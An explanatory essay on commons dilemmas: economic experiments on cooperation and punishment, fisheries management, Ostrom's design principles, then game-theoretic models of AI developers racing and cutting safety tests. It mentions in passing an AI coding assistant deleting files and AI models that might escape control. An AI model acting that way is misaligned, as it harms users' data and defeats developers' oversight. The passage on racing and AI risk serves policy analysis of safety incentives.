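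Another doubt is whether footbinding helped women marry well. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) reports that two-thirds of 7,314 rural women did not marry into a better-off family, and 22 percent married into a poorer one. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips conclude from this research that bound feet made no significant difference to most women's marriages. However, Mackie's trap requires only that parents believed they did, and few parents would have risked a daughter's future to find out. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) supports parts of both accounts. It finds that competition for husbands encouraged the custom and the loss of a daughter's labour discouraged it.

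An eighty-year-old woman interviewed in 2008 recalled an afternoon when her mother showed both motives. Her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, telling her that no one would want her with such big feet, then made her walk home and sit down to spin.

Mackie's account is more convincing for the cities, where the associations recruited and binding stopped first, than for remote villages. Even for the cities, the evidence is thin, because no one surveyed women in the coastal cities while there was still time, and the pledges spread there in the same years as the cotton mills.

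## What experiments and real commons show

In a single season, Ada does best by adding animals whatever Ben does. Economists have offered thousands of people, most of them students, choices with payoffs like hers and paid them real money according to the results. Many hold back at first. Whether they continue depends a great deal on whether they can talk to each other and punish those who don't hold back.

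### Giving to a common fund

In a public-goods game, each person receives some money and decides how much to put into a fund that benefits the whole group, including members who put in nothing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used groups of four. Each member got 20 tokens a round, and each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member. For each token contributed, the contributor therefore got back 0.4 tokens, while the group received 1.6 in total.

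If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one person keeps his tokens while the other three contribute everything, he gets 44 and they get 24 each. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy, and if everyone does it they all stay at 20.

People usually start by contributing part of what they have, then give less over time. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 public goods experiments in which average contributions in the early rounds were between 40 and 60 percent of what people had. In the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. This is probably because many people will contribute as long as others do. When they see someone giving little, they can respond only by giving less themselves, which also hurts the members who were still contributing.

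Fehr and Gächter then gave people another way to respond, which was to assign penalty points to other members after seeing what each had contributed that round. Each point took away 10 percent of the recipient's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and the price rose steeply to 30 tokens for ten. Someone who cares only about money would never pay this in the last round, when there is no future behaviour to influence. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so theory predicts that nobody will ever pay and the option will make no difference.

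It made a large difference to the 112 students who played. Each played ten rounds with penalties and ten without.

| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no penalties | All rounds, penalties | Last round, no penalties | Last round, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group every round | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In one of the stable groups, every member contributed nothing in the last round without penalties and everything in the last round with penalties.

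The penalties made free riding unprofitable. In the stable groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost an average of 68 percent of his earnings. At that rate, a free rider among three full contributors would keep about 14 of his 44 tokens, less than half of the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Students also paid to punish people they were very unlikely to meet again, which Fehr and Gächter attributed to anger.

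### Talk and fines on a shared resource

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports similar tests on a shared resource. In groups of eight, each person divided tokens between a safe investment and a resource that paid less per token as the group put more into it. The pasture where each animal earns 120 − G has the same structure, and eight herders on it would earn about 40 percent of the maximum total profit.

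*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) later reported the results of this whole series of experiments as shares of the maximum yield. The figures leave out what people spent on fines.

| What the group could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine each other without talking | not tested | 39% |
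| Talk once, then fine each other | not tested | 85% |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | not tested | 93% |

When participants had 10 tokens each and could not talk, the groups did about as badly as the theory predicts. With 25 tokens each, they could do much more damage, and they ended up slightly worse off than if they had left the resource alone.

Fines alone produced no net gain after deducting the fines themselves and what people spent to impose them. When groups could also talk once beforehand, they still had 69 percent of the maximum after those costs.

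Game theorists call this kind of conversation cheap talk, because nobody can enforce a promise made in it. In the groups with 10 tokens each, people broke their promises only 19 times in 368 chances, or about 5 percent of the time. They learned only the group's total after each round, so they couldn't tell who had cheated. But complaining at the next meeting that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to stop the cheating. The temptation was greater with 25 tokens, and people broke 13 percent of their promises.

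The experimenters also invited six experienced groups to design their own system of fines. Four did, and their members took more than agreed only 4 percent of the time. In the two groups that declined, members took more than agreed 42 percent of the time, and the groups earned 56 percent of the maximum. These results can't show how much the fines contributed, because there were only six groups and the more cooperative ones may have been readier to agree to fines.

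In the theory of repeated games, the threat to overuse the resource forever after one act of cheating sustains cooperation. Players hardly ever used this threat, and nobody carried it out. They scolded the cheater or paid to impose a fine, then usually went back to limiting their own use. In a later experiment by Ostrom and others, players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Communication again helped more than fines, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

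### Where the laboratory results hold

The stakes in these games are small. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned $34 on average for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. A fisherman who leaves his boat in harbour for a season gives up far more income.

The results also vary from place to place. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public-goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. When players could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player as punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of their tokens across the cities.

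Much of the gap came from students who punished people for contributing as much as they did, or more. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, and in some cities students punished high contributors as heavily as low ones. Revenge explains part of it, since people who had lost tokens in one round were more likely to punish a contributor in the next. Low contributors then had less reason to give more, because doing so no longer protected them from punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this behaviour in countries with weak rule of law and more tolerance for things like tax evasion, though a few dozen students in one city are weak evidence about a country.

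*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest single experiments so far. It varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and the cost of a penalty, across 360 versions with 7,100 people. Penalties raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributed and 1 means that everyone contributed everything. In a second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and chance could just barely explain the drop.

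Outcomes varied widely around those averages. In one version of the second wave, penalties raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81, and in another they cut them from 0.72 to 0.40. Whether players could talk was by far the best predictor of how games with penalties turned out. More rounds made penalties work better only if players could talk, so repeated dealings may do little for people who can't discuss what they expect of each other. The damage a penalty did relative to its cost hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to forecast the results, and none did as well as a fairly simple statistical model.

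People will often join a group that can fine them if they can see that its members earn more. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated a 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. For 30 rounds, participants saw what two groups had earned and chose between them, and only one group let its members reward and fine each other. By the last round, between 64 percent (in Oxford) and 97 percent (in Zurich) had picked the group with fines. Its members contributed far more than the other group's in all seven laboratories, but in Oxford and Warsaw they didn't clearly earn more.

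### Why quotas did not save the cod

Newfoundland's cod collapsed under quotas that were too high, mainly because officials thought there were more fish than there were.

Government scientists estimated the cod stock partly from sample catches and partly from how much the trawlers caught per hour. As the cod declined, the survivors gathered in dense shoals that trawlers could find with sonar, so catches per hour stayed high. Inshore fishermen, who set traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive, complained through the 1980s that the fish were fewer and smaller, but officials gave more weight to the trawlers' figures.

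An error like this carries over directly to the quota. If officials mean to let boats take a fifth of the stock, but there are only half as many fish as they think, the boats take two-fifths.

In 1989 the scientists lowered their estimate sharply. Their usual rule implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set it at 235,000. The lower quota would have closed fish plants in towns with little other work, and its benefit would have come years later. The 1992 fishing ban put some 30,000 people out of work. Ministers expected it to last two years, but Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a small quota. Unusually cold water may have killed some of the cod in the early 1990s, and scientists still disagree about how much this added to the damage from overfishing.

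A limit that binds everyone therefore doesn't help much if it is set at the wrong level. The government also faced the same choice between jobs now and fish later as the companies it regulated.

### Giving each boat a share of the catch

An ordinary quota limits the fleet's total catch but not each boat's, so every owner tries to land as much as possible before the fleet reaches the limit. Catch shares remove that reason to hurry. *Can Catch Shares Save Fisheries*, in Resources, explains that in the most common form, each holder gets a long-lasting percentage of a catch limit that managers reset every year.

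Suppose an owner holds 5 percent of a total allowed catch of 1,000 tonnes. He can land his 50 tonnes whenever prices are good, and a faster boat doesn't entitle him to more. If cutting the total to 800 tonnes now would let managers allow 1,200 later, his own catch would fall to 40 and then rise to 60, so he may support the cut. He would still gain by landing fish he doesn't report, so someone has to check what he lands.

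Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested the idea on records of more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which only 121 had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed as the others. Fisheries that had used catch shares longer were healthier, according to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*.

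It is hard to tell from this comparison whether catch shares themselves protected the fish. Governments chose which fisheries got them, and the early adopters included rich countries with good fisheries science, such as Iceland and New Zealand. Costello and colleagues tried several ways of comparing similar fisheries, but they couldn't measure everything that affects how well a government manages fish. Catches are also an imperfect sign of how many fish are left, because they fall when managers tighten a quota or when buyers lose interest. And catch shares usually come with a firm limit on the total catch, which might have protected the fish by itself.

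Later work supports a narrower claim. There is good evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish, but only weak evidence that they rebuild stocks without a well-chosen limit on the total catch. In 2010 the fisheries scientist Timothy Essington compared 15 North American catch-share programmes with other fisheries, or with the same fisheries before catch shares. On average the fish stocks were no larger, but catches varied less from year to year and stayed closer to the quota. In 2017 Anna Birkenbach and colleagues found that fishing seasons in the United States grew longer after catch shares were introduced, as expected if boats had stopped racing.

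### Commons that users run themselves

Ostrom (1990), in her book *Governing the Commons*, compared shared resources that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. She listed eight features, which she called design principles, that most of the lasting ones had:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people put in is in proportion to what they take out.
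3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In a larger system, small groups handle local matters and belong to bigger bodies that handle the rest.

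One of Elinor Ostrom's cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose residents wrote down rules for their common land in 1483. Buying land in the village did not give someone a right to the summer pasture. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows there than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke this rule and kept half the money.

Good monitoring lets a village keep its fines low enough for people to pay. If Ada and Ben's pasture had a limit of 30 animals each, Ada could gain 225 by secretly keeping 45. If an inspector catches one cheat in ten, only a fine above 2,250 would deter her, which is more than she earns in a season. If he catches nine in ten, a fine just above 250 is enough. Törbel's rule makes cheating easy to catch, because cows are hard to hide and neighbours can see how much hay a family has in its barn.

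Now suppose the fine is 100 for a first offence and 400 for a second, and the official catches nine cheats in ten. Ada still profits from a first offence, since she gains 225 and expects to lose 90. After he catches her once, she expects to lose 360 by cheating again, so she stops. Mild first fines therefore let each selfish herder overgraze a little. But a family that miscounts its animals loses 100 rather than its livelihood, and Ben learns that somebody is checking. Ostrom thought this reassurance mattered most, because many people will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it.

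Giving the official half of the fine also gives him a reason to enforce the rules. In the laboratory, punishers had to pay to punish, and everyone else benefited from the better behaviour without paying. In this example, the official earns 200 by catching a second offence. That could tempt him to invent offences, which is a good reason to make him answer to the herders.

Governments have sometimes wrecked such arrangements. In a 1998 paper, Ostrom describes how many developing countries nationalised forests and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Villagers' own rules lost their legal force, but the governments couldn't pay for enough guards, so in practice the resources became open to anyone. She also cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which canals that farmers built from mud, rock and timber and ran themselves supported better harvests than government systems with concrete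 and iron works. Farmers may have built theirs where water was easier to manage, but the difference is still some evidence against the idea that better engineering makes up for worse rules.

### Larger commons

The obvious objection is that Törbel is small and its families have known each other for centuries. Each resource in Ostrom's book lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 people depending on it. She also knew which ones had survived before she looked for what they had in common. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles, but those studies were also mostly about communities managing local resources. Ostrom (2002) listed the effect of group size among the field's theoretical puzzles. Experiments can't settle the question, since even Alsobay and colleagues used groups of no more than 20.

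One of Ostrom's own cases involved a larger group, made up mostly of strangers. By the 1940s, hundreds of cities, companies and other users were pumping water from the West Basin under Los Angeles faster than rain could replace it, and seawater was seeping into the wells. They took each other to court, which established how much each had been pumping, and most then agreed to cut back by a set proportion if enough of the others did. A court-appointed official now reports every user's pumping each year. The users relied on the state for courts and geological surveys, but they worked out the limits themselves.

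Atlantic bluefin tuna cross the ocean, and many countries catch them. In 2006 scientists advised the countries' joint commission to allow no more than 15,000 tonnes a year from the eastern stock, but the commission allowed 29,500. Three years later, with Monaco proposing a ban on international trade in the fish, the commission cut the limit to 13,500, and the stock has since recovered. The threat of losing the Japanese market probably helped, though better catch records and several good breeding years may have helped too.

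Ostrom argued that groups that govern themselves still need larger bodies to settle disputes between groups, supply scientific knowledge and monitor local performance. She also thought that some resources, such as oceans, were too big for local groups to manage.

### What makes success more likely

Groups have the best chance of preserving a shared resource when they know who the users are, can see what each one takes, can punish cheating without losing too much themselves, and expect to go on dealing with each other. Some warning before the resource fails also helps a great deal. The salt in Los Angeles wells was a warning that no pumper could dispute. Cod give much less warning because they gather in shoals, and the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did badly when they didn't know where the threshold was.

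A group that lacks one of these conditions can't always make up for it with more of another. Heavier fines for Newfoundland's trawlers would have enforced a quota that was too large. Herrmann's students could see every contribution and punish each other at low cost for ten rounds, but in some cities punishment did no good because they punished the wrong people. Talking first might have helped them agree on who deserved punishment. Of these remedies, talking requires the fewest resources and has the strongest experimental support, but most of that support comes from groups whose members could all sit in one room or join one chat.

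## What AI developers share and what each gains by cutting safety

The frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The leaders of these companies could all meet in one room, the setting where talking worked best in the experiments. Whether talking would restrain them depends on what the companies share and on what each would gain by breaking an agreement.

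### A shared danger and a prize

For a frontier developer, restraint means testing a model for longer before releasing it, delaying a release when the tests go badly, or putting more effort into safety research. Each uses time or equipment that could have gone into building a stronger model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes serving customers, research on more capable models, and safety research as competing for the same chips, data centres and electricity.

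Developers compete for a lasting lead over their rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how the first company to develop a technology can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who would find it hard to switch, and secure scarce researchers, data and chips before its rivals do.

AI companies may use up a shared margin of safety, the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know how to control. Each company that advances capability narrows the margin for everyone, and no company can stop the others from doing so. The companies also share the time that governments and researchers have to prepare, and the public's trust, since one company's accident could turn customers and lawmakers against them all.

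The margin of safety differs from grass in two ways. First, companies can widen it through safety research, and if they publish the results, their rivals can use them too. Second, herders want the grass itself, whereas companies narrow the margin as a side effect of pursuing something else, much as a factory pollutes a river. Because the companies are also competing for the same prize, their situation combines Hardin's pasture with the two dye works.

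*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether models have become dangerous, and those tests lose most of their value if a company will go ahead whatever the results.

### Harm to rivals and harm to outsiders

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, compete for a prize worth 100. Either company can shorten its safety tests, which would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lower its rival's by the same amount. Shorter tests would also add 2 points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 200 and society loses 10,000. If Alder shortens its tests, it gains 10 and loses 4 on average, a net gain of 6, while society loses 200.

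| | Birch keeps its tests | Birch cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its tests | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −14, Birch 6 |
| Alder cuts its tests | Alder 6, Birch −14 | Alder −8, Birch −8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both developers cut their tests, neither becomes more likely to win, and each bears the added risk from both. If they agreed to keep the tests, each would gain 8, and society would avoid an expected loss of 400.

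Now suppose that shorter tests don't help either company win, but save each 10 in costs. If both cut their tests, each saves 10 and loses 8, so each gains 2 overall. They have no reason to agree on longer tests, even though society still loses 400. Only someone outside the two companies, such as a government, would have a reason to stop them.

An agreement among developers can therefore prevent the harm they do to each other, but not all of the harm they do to everyone else. Gan notes that in his model, the pace that is best for the companies together still does not account for losses to others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let companies adjust their speed over time, but they too count only the profits that a disaster would destroy.

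### More teams, more hostility and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level once, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

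A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures hostility. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

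s × e/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the risk it creates.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to cut safety enough to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Suppose the leader's safety level is s, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, and the runner-up is behind by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ, so its expected payoff is s − Δ, counting a safe win as 1. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e measures its hostility to the leader. The runner-up no longer gains by overtaking once s falls to Δ/e. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitterly hostile rival (e = 1) therefore keeps a safety level of only 0.3 and causes a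 disaster 70 percent of the time.

In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. With µ at 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| | No one knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
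| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Fewer teams and less hostility make the race safer in every column. The effect of information is less regular. If µ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams that know everything face a 42 percent chance of disaster, compared with 56 percent if each knows only its own capability. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to take risks.

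These percentages come from an invented scale and are not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however narrow the lead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed that assumption for a race between two states. In their version, luck matters too, and a state's chance of winning is

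1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 percent if it is 6, and 98 percent if it is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting precautions then buys a larger chance of victory.

The value of m also determines whether secrecy is safer than openness. States that can see each other's progress may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. Nobody has measured m for AI, so companies can't use the model to decide whether to publish their progress.

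Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, hoping to discourage the United States, but the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This case fits the model, but they offer only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, which is too few to test the model.

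In another version of the model, the loser can also run dangerous tests. Both sides then cut precautions further, because each side's care partly benefits the other. This version is closer to the AI industry, where companies that are behind also train and release powerful models.

### The same resources split among more companies

A company can also endanger everyone by moving staff and chips from safety to speed, even if it never drops a particular test. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between safety and speed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more resources into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

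A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the number of companies matters. Suppose n companies share the industry's resources equally, and each spends a fraction x of its share on speed. A company's chance of winning is its fraction of total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals its own x. The prize is again worth 100, and every company loses 200 in a catastrophe. This version ignores any loss from waiting.

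If one company raises its x slightly, by ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε(n − 1)/(n²x), and a win brings 100 unless there is a catastrophe. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the extra risk could cost it both the prize and the 200. The two effects balance when

100(1 − x)(n − 1)/(n²x) = 300/n, or x = (n − 1)/(4n − 1)

| Companies | Spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected result for each | Result for one that drops out |
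|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 14 | −29 |
| 3 | 18% | −9 | −36 |
| 5 | 21% | −26 | −42 |

The industry has the same total resources in each row, but the share spent on speed rises with the number of companies. With three or more companies, each expects a net loss from the race. Each still takes part because dropping out wouldn't protect it from a catastrophe that another company caused.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same kind of turning point in their fuller model. Above a critical number of companies, the expected value of reaching AGI goes from positive to negative for them, but they still race for it. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few developers.

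A company that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, whereas on the pasture Ben added animals when Ada cut back. In the simplified version, if one of two companies commits to spending 10 percent on speed, the other does best to spend 12 percent instead of 14. It has less reason to hurry because losing to a careful rival is less dangerous. The careful company's expected result rises from 14 to 18, and its rival's rises to 26. The commitment has to be believable because the careful company would do even better by breaking it once its rival had slowed down.

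Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* assumes that a catastrophe happens if any developer loosens its restrictions past some unknown point. Under that assumption, developers are most reckless when there are two of them, and they become more careful as more join. If the prize is half as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the incentive to loosen restrictions is more than twice as strong with two developers as with ten.

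The two models differ in whose carelessness causes harm. In the simplified race, a company suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely when it has many rivals. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer puts everyone at risk, itself included, whether or not it wins. With many rivals it still bears that whole risk, but a small advance is less likely to win it the prize. Polborn's assumption fits the danger that any company's model might escape control, while the simplified race fits a world in which only the first AGI matters. The claim that fewer developers would be safer is a guess until it is clear which danger is greater.

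In Polborn's model, every developer also ends up with the restrictions that the least cautious one is willing to accept, because a rival that adopted tighter ones would lower its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. There is always another equilibrium in which every developer is completely reckless.

### Five factors that help companies cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, identified five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. Four of them correspond to the four numbers in Ada and Ben's original table.

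| Factor | What it means for a company | Effect in the table |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It expects rivals to be careful if it is | Restraint by the other seems more likely |
| Shared upside | It gains more when all are careful | Raises the 3 |
| Low exposure | It loses less by being careful alone | Raises the 0 |
| Low advantage | It gains less by being careless alone | Lowers the 5 |
| Shared downside | It loses more when all are careless | Lowers the 1 |

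Trust can't help when a company gets 5 for being careless while its rival is careful, but only 3 when both are careful. In the stag hunt, being careless alone yields 2 instead of 5, so a company that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. It needs to be half sure of its rival, or only one-third sure if the payoff for being careful alone rises from 0 to 0.5. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI suggested that companies build trust by disclosing how much they spend on safety and by working together on tests of what is safe enough.

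### Does cutting safety pay?

All of these models assume that a company gains something by being less careful. There are several reasons to doubt that it does.

Customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can punish a whole industry. Askell and colleagues accept that these pressures keep many industries fairly safe, but think they are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developers struggle to explain its behavior. Many of the people at risk are also not customers. Cars pose a similar risk. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault, which could endanger pedestrians as well as buyers.

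Courts also struggle to deter catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If Alder had to pay for society's loss of 10,000, a 2-point risk would cost it 200 on average, far more than the 10 it gains. But if Alder is worth only 200, it can't lose more than that, so the same risk costs it only 4 on average. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that many AI companies probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare and uncertain lawsuit. It recommends compulsory insurance because insurers would gain nothing from the race and could insist on precautions.

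Competition may well improve safety where failures are common and customers notice them, as when a coding assistant deletes files. It does much less to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Another objection is that safety work makes products better. An AI model that reliably does what users ask is safer and easier to sell. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model risky technology races between states and treat spending on safety and on progress as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. This is a good reason to expect companies to do some safety research without any agreement. They will do it for as long as it is profitable, but the dispute is about the work beyond that point, such as three more months of tests on a model that is ready to sell.

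The winner may also gain less than it does in the models. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. These advantages often outweigh those of being first. In the example of Alder and Birch, a company that cuts its tests loses 4 and raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If the prize is below 40, that extra chance is worth less than 4, and neither company would cut its tests.

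On the other hand, AI that helps build better AI could make an early lead grow. RAND, an American research institute, calls such a widening lead a "decisive economic advantage" and distinguishes it from a temporary head start. Askell and colleagues argue that even in a race with no finish line, rivals who must keep pace year after year have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

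### Dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

If companies do gain by cutting safety, the kind of game depends on how the risks they create combine. In the example, each company that cut its tests added 2 points of risk. Changing only those risks produces all three games.

| Risk if one cuts | Risk if both cut | Effect on a company of cutting when its rival doesn't | Effect of cutting when its rival does | Game |
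|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 points | Gains 6 | Gains 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 points | 6 points | Loses 2 | Gains 10 | Stag hunt |
| 2 points | 20 points | Gains 6 | Loses 26 | Chicken |

In the stag hunt, one careless company creates all the danger, so a second adds none and might as well compete. In chicken, the danger is far worse if both are careless, perhaps because nobody has time to deal with two emergencies at once.

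*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the stag hunt. It concerns whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at all. Let p be the chance that building it ends in doom, W the value of winning and D the damage from doom, with a value of 0 if nobody builds. A developer that builds alone expects

(1 − p) × W − p × D

This is negative when p is above W/(W + D). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a developer whose rival holds back does best to hold back too whenever p is above 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. But if the rival will build anyway, holding back doesn't remove the danger, so the developer prefers to build too.

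In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China, and call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that make superintelligence seem worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous, since it could lead to war or to AI that nobody controls.

The argument is sound, but it applies only if every developer's own estimate of p is above the threshold. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a company whose leaders put p at 5 percent would still build even if all the others stopped, and the others would then have no reason to wait. Leaders may also value winning far more than the public does. One commenter on the post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to prevent death from ageing has a strong personal reason to hurry.

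The stag hunt also depends on the assumption that only the first superintelligence matters. According to the post, if the losing developer's AI could also cause doom, holding back might be best even when a rival builds. A company deciding whether to drop one test faces a much smaller risk than one deciding whether to build superintelligence, so the same two companies could be in a stag hunt over the largest decisions and a prisoner's dilemma over the small ones that lead up to them.

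### Talk that starts a race

In a stag hunt, a company that believes its rivals are racing will race too, even if they are not. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could encourage companies and governments to cut corners. A 2019 commentary published by CNAS, an American think tank, argued that the perception of a race endangers each country more than falling behind does.

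The atomic bomb shows how this can happen. Albert Einstein had urged the American government to act, but Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying later that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. More recently, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

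But people also talk about a race because they see one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves pointed to companies competing for a small number of researchers and governments announcing plans to lead the field. If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, calmer language won't change much.

### Evidence that would tell the games apart

If a company lengthens its safety tests once it has a long and secure lead, competition was probably what kept them short. If it doesn't, the tests are more likely short because most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders, and in that case an agreement with rivals wouldn't help much.

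Rivals' reactions to one company's restraint would also help show which game developers are in, provided that rivals can verify the restraint and the company can't easily reverse it. Rivals should become more careful in a stag hunt, become less careful in chicken, and carry on as before in a simple prisoner's dilemma. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down, though in their model this happens without any change in trust.

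Whether a company supports a common rule could show whom the company endangers. Alder and Birch would both welcome a binding rule on testing if shorter tests gave neither an advantage over the other, and would both oppose it if shorter tests saved them money. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that companies may therefore support regulation without being public-spirited. Established companies may also support costly rules for a worse reason, which is to keep new competitors out. Support for a rule is better evidence when the rule costs the company as much as its rivals than when the company already meets it.

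Executives' statements that they would slow down if everyone else did are weak evidence of whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because an executive might say this in either situation.

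## Whether a shared danger slows an AI race

If an AI disaster would ruin every developer, each has a selfish reason to be careful. Economists have recently modelled how much this restrains developers, and their results range from no restraint to enough restraint to make a law unnecessary.

### A loss that comes either way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players, such as companies or countries, that can each launch an AGI. The first to launch takes the prize. If the AI does not do what its developer intended, both players suffer the resulting disaster.

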